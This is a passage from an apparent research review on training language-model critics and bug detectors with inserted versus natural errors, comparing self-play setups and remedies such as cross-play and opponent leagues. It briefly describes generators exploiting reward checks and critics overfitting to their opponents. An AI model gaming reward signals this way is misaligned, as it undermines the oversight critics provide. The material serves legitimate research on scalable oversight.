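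The researchers then cut off solutions just after their first error and had the trained models continue. The natural errors came from counterparts of these models trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of inserted multiplication errors and 78% of natural ones, but its rate of correct repairs fell from 99% to 40%. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. The training also improved final answers only slightly, by less than five percentage points in multiplication and about ten in Sudoku for two of the three models.

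One likely reason is that the errors were in different places. In the coverage test, the script had to insert an error at the step where the model had gone wrong, but in training it chose steps at random, so most inserted errors fell on steps that the model could redo correctly. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original error. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*. After a reasoning model first misquotes a table, it often relies on its own earlier text instead of the table.

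Sudoku fits this explanation less well, because checking a move only requires comparing it with the numbers already on the grid, which is easier than finding the move. But Wu and colleagues measured the script's coverage only for multiplication, so the Sudoku script may have missed many of the errors the models naturally make.

The results are also weaker evidence about a separate critic than about self-correction. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they were judging errors made by a near-copy of themselves. A critic with different weaknesses might catch the same errors easily. But self-play is much closer to the setting Wu and colleagues studied when both players start as copies of one model and the critic later reviews that model's work.

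### Why the results differ

The three studies seem to disagree partly because they measure success differently. The teams that used scripts compared one model's results on inserted and natural errors, and found a large drop on the natural ones. CriticGPT's 62.8% is a comparison with human reviewers, and a critic can beat those reviewers while doing worse on natural errors than on inserted ones. McAleese and colleagues also found signs of a gap when they compared inserted and natural bugs.

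| | He and colleagues | McAleese and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inserted the errors | A script, at random | Contractors, with a critic to beat | A script modelled on the models' own errors |
| Model | 340 million parameters | GPT-4 family | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Training | Labelled examples | Reward | Imitation |
| Task | Flag a buggy function | Write a critique of ChatGPT's code | Correct its own work |

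The way the errors are made probably explains some of the remaining difference. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that the same model made deliberately and accidentally. They told an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 either to plant a bug in a program or to add a feature, and in the second case kept the attempts that broke an existing test. The deliberate bugs clustered in a few types, while the accidental ones had a mix of types closer to that in human code. Claude Sonnet 4 could repair 54.6% of the deliberate bugs but only 41.4% of the accidental ones. Training on the accidental bugs also produced better bug-fixing models from less data.

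Accidental bugs can still be unrealistic. The changes that introduced them touched an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.2 for the patches in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70.8% of the real bugs, so the accidental ones were harder than the errors they were meant to resemble.

The strength of the original model matters too. CuBERT had to learn what a bug looks like almost entirely from inserted examples. ChatGPT could already find more of the inserted bugs than the contractors could, so CriticGPT's training mostly improved an existing skill. A strong model may keep much of what it knows about other kinds of error, though CriticGPT's omissions suggest it loses some.

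Training by reward may also carry over better than imitation. Wu and colleagues' models learned to write a fixed phrase after an error, whether or not they had checked the step. Rewarding good critiques can instead strengthen any way of checking that works. *Pigeonholing* (2026), in which models learned to ignore errors placed earlier in a conversation, gives some support for this. When the errors were in the model's own previous replies, adding them to reinforcement learning made accuracy 43% higher than the same training without them, on different question sets from those used in training. But the models had to avoid being misled by errors, not find them, and the experiment did not compare reward with imitation.

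No study has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Reward alone is certainly not sufficient, since reinforcement learning also taught CriticGPT to pass over the rarer kinds of error.

### Newer tests on natural errors

Natural errors can be harder to find even for a critic that has never trained on inserted ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug made by a language model, and a version with one small inserted change, such as a swapped operator. Each reviewer saw one version at a time. In total, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at similar rates in the two comparisons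 (22% and 21%).

This gap cannot come from overfitting to inserted errors, because Mahmud prompted the models without training them. It may arise because an inserted change stands out from the code around it, whereas a language model writes a natural bug as part of code that looks right throughout. To show that training has caused a gap, researchers need to test the model on both kinds of error before and after training, because a gap that was already there may have another cause.

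Labels for natural errors need checking as well. Mahmud started with 120 designs, but in six of them the supposedly buggy version worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss. A critic can also give a correct verdict with a bad explanation. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but identified the defect in only 41%.

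*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports an even larger gap, but it is harder to interpret. The paper scores automated code reviews by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on inserted bugs and 0.066 on real bug fixes. But the real changes had a median of 117 lines, compared with five for the inserted ones. The researchers also treated any code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, even though many fixes included unrelated tidying. On a separate set of 50 real changes, with problems that people had selected and described, the same model scored 0.364. Much of the drop on real bug fixes therefore probably reflects that test's labels and long changes, not only the difference between inserted and natural bugs.

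In at least one case, training on inserted errors carried over well to natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors that look for false claims in reviews of scientific papers and were trained only on errors inserted by a language model. Annotators found 20 natural errors in 1,161 real reviews, and one detector caught all 20. Its true recall could still be lower, since a detector with 86% recall would catch all 20 about once in twenty such tests. It also had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. Flagging 22% of reviews at random would have caught only four or five of the errors, so the detector had clearly learned something useful. But if the 20 errors were in separate reviews, it raised about 250 false alarms for people to check, and only about 7% of its alarms were right.

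Adding other training data to inserted errors can also bring a smaller improvement. *SAFE* (2026) compares two verifiers that guide models through questions requiring several facts. One trained only on inserted errors, and the other also trained on hard cases that the researchers chose after analysing its failures. The extra cases improved results by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and by 4.2 points on the hardest set of questions.

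Natural errors are sometimes common enough to train on directly. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B misquoted or left out table data in 14% of its answers to one set of questions. They trained a four-billion-parameter critic on that model's answers, first by imitation and then by reward. On natural errors, including some from outside its training source, the critic's average F1 was 78.2%, up 8.65 points from before this training. A larger model that could see the right answers labelled the errors for the evaluation, and its labels were about 93% accurate in a manual check.

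Automated reviewers in everyday use provide another kind of evidence, because programmers decide whether to act on each comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers change their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. These figures are a rough guide to precision, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. They do not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

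Recall on natural errors also depends on who decides which errors count. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents based on ten models searched whole software projects for bugs, and the best found only 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. A panel of language models nevertheless judged most of the agents' reports to be real bugs. The agents tended to find local faults, such as a wrong comparison or an arithmetic mistake, which scripts can also easily insert. The maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of input and errors in the parts of a program that other software uses. Their fixes leave out any bug that nobody noticed or thought worth fixing, so the agents' low recall does not mean that they would miss four-fifths of all bugs.

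## What happens when the error-maker is trained as well

Training the error-maker could help a critic by giving it harder errors, or harm it by giving it less realistic ones. Most of the relevant experiments use program code, where unit tests can confirm that a bug is real.

### BugLab and its fixed rules

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes an early version of the contest, built at Microsoft Research. The system, BugLab, trains two networks together. A selector puts a bug into a Python function, and a detector has to find and undo it. The selector can only pick a place in the function and apply one of a fixed set of rewriting rules. These rules replace one variable with another, swap two arguments of a function call, change an operator (< to >, for example) or change a common value (0 to 1, or True to False). Even a small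 example function in the paper allows 63 possible rewrites.

Ideally, the detector would always train on whichever rewrite it handles worst. Trying every rewrite of every function would take too long, so the selector learns to predict the worst one. The joint objective is

max_φ min_θ E[ L(D_θ(s′), r⁻¹) ]

Here the selector, with weights φ, chooses a rewrite r that turns a function s into s′. The detector D, with weights θ, must identify r⁻¹, the rewrite that restores s. L is the detector's loss, and E is an average over functions and the selector's choices. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and φ to raise it. In practice, the selector proposes five bugs per function, and the detector trains on these and on the unaltered function. The selector then learns to choose whichever of the five bugs gave the highest loss.

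Allamanis and colleagues tested the detector on random bugs and on 2,374 real ones that programmers had fixed in public Python projects. They also tested it on the fixed versions of the real functions, to see whether it would leave correct code alone. The table gives the percentages that the graph neural network version of the detector got right.

| Bugs used in training | Random-bug test | Real bugs found and repaired | Fixed code accepted |
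|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of random bugs | 62.4 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Fresh random bugs throughout | 69.4 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
| The selector's bugs | 69.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| The selector's bugs, with extra variation in the code | 70.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 30% is relative and compares the first and last rows. The last row also reflects harmless changes to the training code, such as renamed variables and deleted comments. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of training the selector, which made almost no difference on random bugs but raised the score on real bugs by three points, the opposite of what overfitting to the selector would produce. Training the selector also led to more false alarms on code that had already been fixed, but a measure that combines precision and recall over all alarm thresholds improved from 0.108 to 0.160, so the detector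 was not simply flagging more code.

The selector produced a better detector of real bugs than random insertion did, although its mix of bugs was slightly less realistic. Across the seven kinds of bug that Allamanis and colleagues count, the total variation distance from the real mix is about 0.24 for the selector and 0.19 for random insertion. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs but only 11.9% of the real ones, and wrong values made up 12.4% instead of 3.7%. Wrong comparisons were too rare, at 7.4% instead of 17.1%. The researchers conclude that BugLab produces "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic bugs", and they suspect that the selector avoided bugs that were too easy to teach the detector much.

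Fixed rules ensure that every bug comes with its location and repair, and they prevent the selector from making bizarre edits. But the detector never trains on anything outside the rules, and this test could not reveal that gap because the team had collected only real bugs that the rules could describe.

BugLab also has no validity check, so some of its "bugs" are harmless. Python's find function returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so changing "equals −1" to "is at most −1" has no effect. The detector learned to flag such code anyway. The team examined 1,000 of its warnings about popular Python packages, and only 19 pointed to real bugs. Most of the false alarms concerned values. Many of these were default settings, such as the number of times to retry a connection, where another number would also work. The researchers suspect that many of the selector's changes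 to values were also harmless.

### Bugs without fixed rules

Choi and colleagues did not restrict how their generator could edit programs. Their method, generator–fixer self-play, trains a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in two roles. As the generator, the model receives a programming task with a correct solution and rewrites the solution to contain a bug. The bug is valid if the program still runs but fails at least one unit test. As the fixer, the model receives the task, the buggy program and the test output. Its reward is 1 if its repair passes every test and 0 otherwise.

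The generator's reward depends on how difficult the bug is. The fixer tries to repair each valid bug four times, and ρ is the share of attempts that succeed. The generator earns:

- −1 if the bug is invalid
- 1 if ρ is between 0.25 and 0.75
- −0.2 if ρ is 0 or 1
- 0 for any other value of ρ.

With four attempts, the last case can't occur, so the generator earns 1 whenever the fixer succeeds one, two or three times. If the fixer's true chance of repairing a valid bug is p, the generator's expected reward is 1.2 × (1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴) − 0.2. This is 0.85 when p is 0.5, and about 0.21 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

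Unlike the generator in the Self-Play Critic, this one earns no reward for errors that always defeat its opponent. It therefore has less incentive to produce errors that are impossible to catch, but neither generator is rewarded for making its errors realistic.

### The same tasks with bugs from four sources

To find out whether the fixer was learning to repair bugs in general, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench. It contains 127 tasks that the model did not train on, each with four buggy programs from different sources. The task and its tests stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the bugs. The sources are:

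- human bugs, for which annotators made one to four small changes to a correct solution, imitating mistakes such as off-by-one errors
- human-edited bugs, for which annotators altered a failed attempt by GPT-5 mini while keeping it wrong
- failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same model that the researchers trained
- failed attempts by gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model.

Only the two sets of unedited failed attempts consist purely of natural errors. The human bugs are errors that annotators inserted into correct programs and designed to look natural.

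The sources produce different bugs even for the same task. One task is to sum each row of a table, run a standard statistical analysis on the totals and plot the result. The annotator changed the settings of the analysis and the chart, while both language models summed the columns instead.

### Progress in the contest and decline outside it

Choi and colleagues first confirmed that both the generator and the fixer improved during training. A frozen fixer repaired fewer of the bugs made by later generators, and later fixers repaired more of the bugs made by a frozen generator. On BugSourceBench, however, the repair rate rose early in training and then fell, most on the two bug sources that involved people. The researchers call this distribution drift and attribute it to the fixer overfitting to the generator's changing bugs.

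The table shows the percentage of bugs that each model repaired. In the second row, the fixer trained with a frozen generator. In the last row, the generator could only choose from predefined changes to a program's structure, much as in BugLab.

| Training | Qwen | gpt-oss-20b | Human | Human-edited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.0 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Frozen generator | 10.2 | 12.6 | 58.3 | 30.7 | 27.9 |
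| Self-play | 8.7 | 12.6 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 |
| Self-play with fixed changes | 3.9 | 3.1 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 23.4 |

Self-play still beat the original model on all four sources. The later decline was from self-play's own peak, and these scores do not show the model ending up worse than it began. (The paper's text gives about 30.8% for the original model on human bugs, but in its tables that figure belongs to the human-edited ones.)

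However, the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by testing versions on 81 additional tasks with bugs from all four sources. A developer who had only the results of the contest between the two models would have seen both improve and had no reason to stop training before the decline.

The differences in the table are also small. The self-play model repaired about 17 more of the 508 bugs than the original model and about six more than the model with a frozen generator. The frozen-generator model also had an advantage, because its training included some bugs from the benchmark's four sources, though on separate tasks. Training the generator therefore seems to have done no harm overall, as long as training stopped at the right time.

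Other results in the paper are less favourable to self-play. In a comparison of shared and separate weights, ordinary self-play scored only 20.9% on average and 31.7% on human bugs, far below the original model. Choi and colleagues don't explain why these figures are so much lower than the ones above. Using separate models for the generator and the fixer gave 19.6%, so sharing weights does not seem to cause the problem. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B as the starting model, self-play raised the average from 20.2% to 21.6%, but the frozen generator did slightly better, at 22.3%. Self-play also lost 0.8 points on each of the two human sources, or about one bug in 127.

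On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, the original Qwen model repaired 55.0%, the model trained with a frozen generator repaired 54.6%, and the self-play model repaired 58.7%. Self-play can therefore teach repair skills that carry over to unfamiliar bugs.

Restricting the generator to fixed changes left the model worse than before training on three of the four sources in BugSourceBench. BugLab's rules had worked better on real bugs, but its test contained only bugs that fitted the rules. A language model's failed program can contain errors that no single small edit would produce.

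Choi and colleagues attribute the drift to a reward that depends on whether tests fail, not on whether the bugs are realistic. Anchoring the contest to a set of realistic bugs made the repair rate more stable, which supports their explanation. Ordinary overfitting may also have contributed, since the model went through the same 900 training tasks ten times.

### Why repair is an imperfect substitute for criticism

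A fixer is told that the program is wrong and which tests failed, information that a critic usually has to discover for itself. Choi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, show how much this help can matter.

| Source of the bugs | Repaired without test output | Repaired with test output |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Human-edited | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen | 19.7% | 44.9% |
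| gpt-oss-20b | 17.3% | 50.4% |

The test output did not change the fixer's repair rate on human bugs but more than doubled it on the language models' natural errors. A critic of language models most needs to find these natural errors, and it would often have to do so without test output. The fixer also never sees a correct program, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. A critic trained in the same way might drift more or less than the fixer did.

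### Self-play inside real software projects

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* reports a larger experiment at Meta that showed no sign of a late decline. Its system, SSR, trains a 32-billion-parameter model to plant and repair bugs in whole software projects. The generator explores a project, works out how to run its tests and plants a bug. It also weakens the tests that would expose the bug. The solver then receives the missing tests as its description of what to fix.

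SSR automatically checks that the chosen tests passed before the change and that some fail afterwards. It also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file wasn't needed for the bug, and SSR rejects the whole attempt.

The solver tries each bug eight times. If it always or never succeeds, the generator earns −0.8. Otherwise the generator earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A bug that fails the checks earns −1. One success in eight gives the generator 0.775, while four give it only 0.1. This reward favours hard bugs much more strongly than the one Choi and colleagues used.

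Over 150 training steps, SSR's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, SSR scored higher than the same model trained on human-prepared tasks and tests. Both benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, unlike SSR's training tasks.

The way the generator made its bugs may explain part of the difference from Choi and colleagues' results. The solver learned least when the prompt only asked for a bug, because the generator then mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It learned more when the generator removed large pieces of code. It learned most when the generator mixed such removals with reversals of old changes in the project's history, which can bring back bugs that programmers made. SSR also turns the solver's failed repairs into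 new bugs, so its training includes some natural errors.

The generator may also have adapted to the solver less than its reward suggests. When the researchers rewarded it only for passing the checks and ignored the solver's success rate, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single success rate is too noisy to teach the generator what makes a bug hard. A model that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse, so producing new bugs during training still mattered.

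The paper doesn't break down its results by the type or origin of the bugs, so an improvement in the average could hide a decline on some groups.

The researchers expect trouble if self-play continues for long enough. They describe a "tunnel-vision" generator that sticks to one narrow kind of problem and adjusts its difficulty. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, for example, the generator can add digits indefinitely. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) also lists over-specialisation to a narrow range of generated problems as a risk to stable training.

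### Cases that the generator leaves out

A small experiment shows how a learner can make errors on cases that its generator rarely produces. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, first trained a four-billion-parameter model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model would usually answer one instead of two when asked how many of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 are at most 5. It then wrote its own tasks and practised on them, with answers based on programs written by the original model, which did not misread the phrase.

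After three rounds, the model answered such questions correctly 23% to 58% of the time, up from 3% to 5%. But it also became more likely to make a new mistake, counting the next number above the limit when the limit itself was missing from the list. Asked how many of 3, 5 and 8 are at most 6, it might include the 8 and answer three. It overcounted in 18% to 38% of its answers to these questions, where the old misreading would have led to the right answer.

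The generator had almost never written such a question, leaving the limit out of the list in only four of 10,924 tasks. When the researchers asked for more, it produced none among the 2,061 tasks that they could check. The gap came partly from their set-up, because every example they had used to teach the misreading included the limit. They also didn't test whether the lack of such questions caused the new mistake. Still, a test made up only of questions where the old belief led to wrong answers would have shown only improvement.

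### Two tests outside code

By late 2026, two studies had compared trained and frozen error-makers outside programming, and in both the trained one gave better results.

*Hallucination Self-Play* is the closer of the two to critic training. Its detector reads a document and an answer, and decides whether the document supports the answer. Its generator writes unsupported answers. The generator's reward rises as the detector catches fewer of them, but is zero if the detector catches none. To count as unsupported, an answer must either omit the known correct answer or name something that appears in neither the question nor the document. Without these checks, the generator learned to write accurate answers, which the detector rightly accepted. None of the ten answers the researchers then examined was a real hallucination, compared with nine in ten with the checks.

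The researchers tested the detector on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests of whether documents support a text's claims. The scores are average F1.

| Generator | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Frozen | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Freezing the generator made the detector worse. The researchers say that the generator's hallucinations soon became too easy to teach the detector anything, but that alone wouldn't explain a drop of almost ten points. Labelling mistakes may also have contributed, as they may have in the Self-Play Critic's unsuccessful version of round 2.

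With the trained generator, the detector did not improve on every part of the collection. On the part taken from RAGTruth, which supplied the human labels for the detector's first training, its score fell from 93.5 to 88.1 over the two rounds. With the frozen generator, the score fell to 79.4.

In a separate experiment, the researchers evaluated another detector on RAGTruth's own test, in which people had marked hallucinations in language models' answers. After three rounds of self-play, the detector's recall rose from 63.1% to 72.4%, while its precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. This is good evidence that a critic can learn to catch more natural errors by playing against a trained generator. But three rounds may be too few for drift to appear, and the researchers did not measure whether the generator's hallucinations became less realistic.

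In the other study, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recover from errors in its own partial solutions to mathematics problems. In one role, the model rewrites a short passage of a correct solution to include a mistake, and earns reward if the final answer comes out wrong. In the other role, it continues from the altered passage and earns reward if it still reaches the right answer. It also learns to imitate short corrections that it wrote while it could see the original passage.

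The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on two tests that use grade-school problems. In the first, the model has to reach the right answer after GPT-5 has corrupted part of a solution. In the second, it has to find the first wrong step in a complete solution and explain the mistake.

| Source of the errors in training | Recovers from GPT-5's errors | Finds and explains the first error |
|---|---|---|
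| No training | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Frozen copy of the model | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 68.5% |
| Copy that kept learning | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The model that faced a learning opponent recovered from GPT-5's errors slightly more often than the model that had trained on them, so it had learned to recover from more than its own opponent's errors. But training the opponent was not enough by itself. Without the corrections to imitate, the two scores were 34.4% and 28.7%, lower than with a frozen opponent.

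The improvement was much smaller when the errors were natural. When Li and colleagues asked the trained model to revise its own wrong solutions, it reached the right answer 10.7% of the time, up from 4.2% before training. These problems were harder for the model, which had already failed to solve them, so the smaller gain may reflect their difficulty as well as the origin of the errors.

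## Tests for the overfitting and ways to reduce it

A generator and a critic can both improve at self-play while the critic gets worse at finding natural errors. A test for overfitting therefore needs errors that the critic's generator did not write.

### Recall on natural errors by kind and source

The most direct test measures the critic's recall on natural errors before and after self-play, separately for each kind of error and each source, because an average can hide a decline in one of them. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary self-play raised the average repair rate, but the rate for misused library functions fell from 20% to 18%.

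Every source should supply errors on the same tasks, as in BugSourceBench. Otherwise, differences in task difficulty could be mistaken for overfitting. Even on the same tasks, the kinds of error differ between sources. When GPT-4o sorted the benchmark's bugs by type, those from gpt-oss-20b more often came from missing special cases, while Qwen's more often involved data types and library functions.

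The test also needs many errors. With 127 errors and a true recall of 50%, chance can move the measured recall by about nine points either way. A type of error that makes up 5% of a collection of 400 errors has only 20 examples, which increases the margin to about 22 points.

### New generators against a frozen critic

Researchers can also freeze the critic and train a new generator solely to beat it, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifiers. If the new generator wins often, the critic has a weakness. If it fails, the researchers have learned only that one kind of generator could not win within one training budget. A failed attack is more reassuring when the new generator comes from another model family and has trained for longer than the original.

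An attack can succeed with errors that nobody would make, so its success doesn't show that the critic will miss natural errors. DeepMind's work on StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time, suggests a way to test for that. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a program that outranked 99.8% of the game's ranked human players. The researchers tested AlphaStar against held-out opponents trained to follow particular human strategies, and it did better against them as training went on. A similar test for a critic would use held-out generators, each trained to write one kind of natural error.

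### Classifiers that look for altered work

A separate classifier can test a passage for signs of tampering. If equal numbers of items come from two sources, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the sources. An accuracy of 75% therefore means the distance is at least 0.5.

When McAleese and colleagues trained such classifiers on CriticGPT's data, accuracy improved smoothly with classifier size. So if a small classifier fails, that is weak evidence that a much larger critic has no signs to use.

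A classifier's success at telling altered code from unaltered code is also ambiguous. Altered code contains a bug and unaltered code often doesn't, so the classifier may simply have found the bug. Comparing inserted errors with natural ones removes this problem, because both sets of code contain bugs. Another option is to show the critic the generator's correct rewrites, which the validity check normally discards. If the critic flags these much more often than a solver's correct steps, it is probably reacting to the generator's style.

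Natural errors from different sources also differ. Choi and colleagues used a model that represents each code change as a list of numbers, with similar changes getting similar lists, and found that bugs clustered by which of the four sources they came from. If a classifier can tell inserted errors from natural ones with 80% accuracy, that would be less worrying if it could separate two models' natural errors just as well.

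### Cross-play between training runs

Cross-play tests for this overfitting without requiring naturally occurring errors. Researchers repeat the self-play training several times, changing only the random seed, then test each critic on errors made by the generators from the other runs.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to measure how far agents overfit to the partners or opponents they train with. They put the results of D runs into a table with D rows and D columns, which they call a joint policy correlation matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average total reward when player 1 from run i plays player 2 from run j. Players on the diagonal learned together. If D̄ is the average on the diagonal and Ō is the average elsewhere, the average proportional loss is

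R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

In a game of laser tag on a small map, D̄ was 30.44 and Ō was 20.03, so the loss was 34%. On the largest map, it was 72%. In two other games, where players collected apples or walked to a destination, the loss was at most about 2%. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that players in those games did not need to coordinate.

For critics, each entry can be the share of a generator's real errors that a critic from the same run or a different one catches. Here is an invented example.

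| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 92% | 66% | 58% |
| Critic 2 | 61% | 88% | 68% |
| Critic 3 | 64% | 61% | 90% |

On average, the critics catch 90% of their own generators' errors and 63% of the other runs' errors, a proportional loss of (90 − 63)/90, or 30%. Every generator counts equally in both averages, so the loss can't arise just because one generator writes errors that are harder to catch.

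A low loss is harder to interpret. Each critic was trained on its own generator's errors, which raises the figures on the diagonal, but that generator was also trained to exploit the critic's weaknesses, which lowers them, and the two effects can cancel out. Runs that share a base model can also share blind spots. If none of the generators ever misapplies a theorem, all the critics may accept misapplied theorems and still pass the test. Using a different base model for each run makes the test stricter, though every extra run takes as much compute as the first.

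### Keeping old opponents in the mix

A critic is less likely to forget how to detect an old error if training keeps presenting it. AlphaGo's pool of earlier opponents served this purpose. A critic needs only the old errors, which take almost no space to store.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller version of AlphaStar's training. A program that played only against its latest version reached an Elo rating of 1,519, and one that played half its games against earlier versions reached a similar 1,540. But the first program forgot much more. Its win rate against whichever earlier version was hardest for it to beat averaged 46% over training, compared with about 70% for the second. Playing only earlier versions, all equally often, also limited forgetting but reduced the rating to 1,143.

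Choosing old opponents equally often wastes many games on those the player already beats. AlphaStar mostly chooses them with probability proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the player's current win rate against an opponent and a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. The same rule can be applied to a critic by using the share of each old generator's errors it catches as w. If the critic catches 95%, 80% and 50% of the errors from three old generators, then with p = 2, those generators would supply about 1%, 14% and 85% of the old errors in its next round of training. When AlphaStar's agents are losing too often, they use w(1 − w) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength.

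Old versions can also supplement opponents that people design. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against hand-written players with deliberate flaws, such as betting too aggressively, and against many of its own earlier versions, whose flaws nobody had to think of in advance. A critic could similarly train on both scripted errors and old generated ones. However, the old errors would include only the kinds that earlier generators made.

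### Leagues with dedicated exploiters

AlphaStar's training also includes opponents whose only purpose is to expose weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise instead of trying to become good all-round players themselves.

The full group of opponents, called the league, has three kinds of agents. Main agents learn to beat every opponent. Main exploiters train against the main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. When an exploiter succeeds or reaches its time limit, a frozen copy of it joins the league. Main exploiters then return to their original weights, which came from imitating human games, and start looking for another weakness.

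In the smaller version of the training, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. With the same two additions, a score for how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

Training the full league takes a lot of computation. Its 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 specialised chips, or about 17,000 chip-days in total. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three roles greatly increase the computation needed. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league in which a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days.

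In critic training, a main exploiter would be a generator that the developer repeatedly resets to a version that imitates natural errors, then trains against the latest critic. This would search more widely than one generator that keeps adapting, but the developer would have to train many generators for each critic.

The league also relied on human games throughout. Training penalized agents for moving away from the imitation policy, and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a strategy drawn from a human game. Without any human data, the rating was 149. Starting from the imitation policy raised it to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the sampled strategies raised it to 1,540. A generator could likewise draw a natural error from a collection and get extra reward for writing one of the same kind. If the collection were representative, this would also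 keep the kinds of error in roughly natural proportions.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues propose a more systematic way to choose opponents, called policy-space response oracles. Applied to critics and generators, it would work as follows:

1. Test every critic so far against every generator so far, and put the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and calculate how often each critic and each generator should play, for example at equilibrium.
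3. Train a new critic against this mixture of generators, and a new generator against the mixture of critics.
4. Add both to the table and repeat.

Fictitious play is the special case in which all earlier opponents play equally often. An equilibrium mixture can leave some opponents out, and the new player may then do badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every opponent a minimum probability of being selected.

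A faster version, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, cut the loss in laser tag from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. With their training partners, the agents earned 7% less on the smallest map and 17% less in the game of walking to a destination. These results used a mixture of all the policies learned, and the final policy alone had a loss of 14.7% on the smallest map. A developer would therefore have to keep several critics and choose among them at random, or accept a smaller benefit.

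Lanctot and colleagues' poker results show that resisting a worst-case opponent and beating ordinary ones are partly separate goals. A version of fictitious play eventually became less exploitable than their method, but their method won more against fixed opponents. Solvers whose mistakes aren't meant to deceive are more like the fixed opponents.

### Generators from several model families

Using generators from different model families could produce errors that a single base model would not. The evidence for this remedy is indirect and mixed. Pathak and Dufour's image classifiers with different designs had blind spots that only partly overlapped, but the judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* came to accept many of the same wrong answers even though they came from three model families.

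The developer also has to train several models with reinforcement learning and keep each generator and the critic fairly evenly matched. Prompting other companies' models without training them would cost less, but those generators would not adapt when the critic learned to catch their errors.

### Finishing on a few hundred real errors

Another approach is to train the critic on generated errors first, even though they are unrealistic, and then correct for this by training it on real ones. He et al. trained their bug detectors in these two phases. For misused variables, the first phase used 147,409 functions with inserted bugs and the same number of correct ones. The second used only 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions, so that the detector also learned how rare bugs are.

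The table compares this with other ways of using the data. All figures are percentages, measured on real bugs with realistic proportions of correct code.

| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Both mixed together | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.5 |
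| Two phases, both with inserted bugs | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
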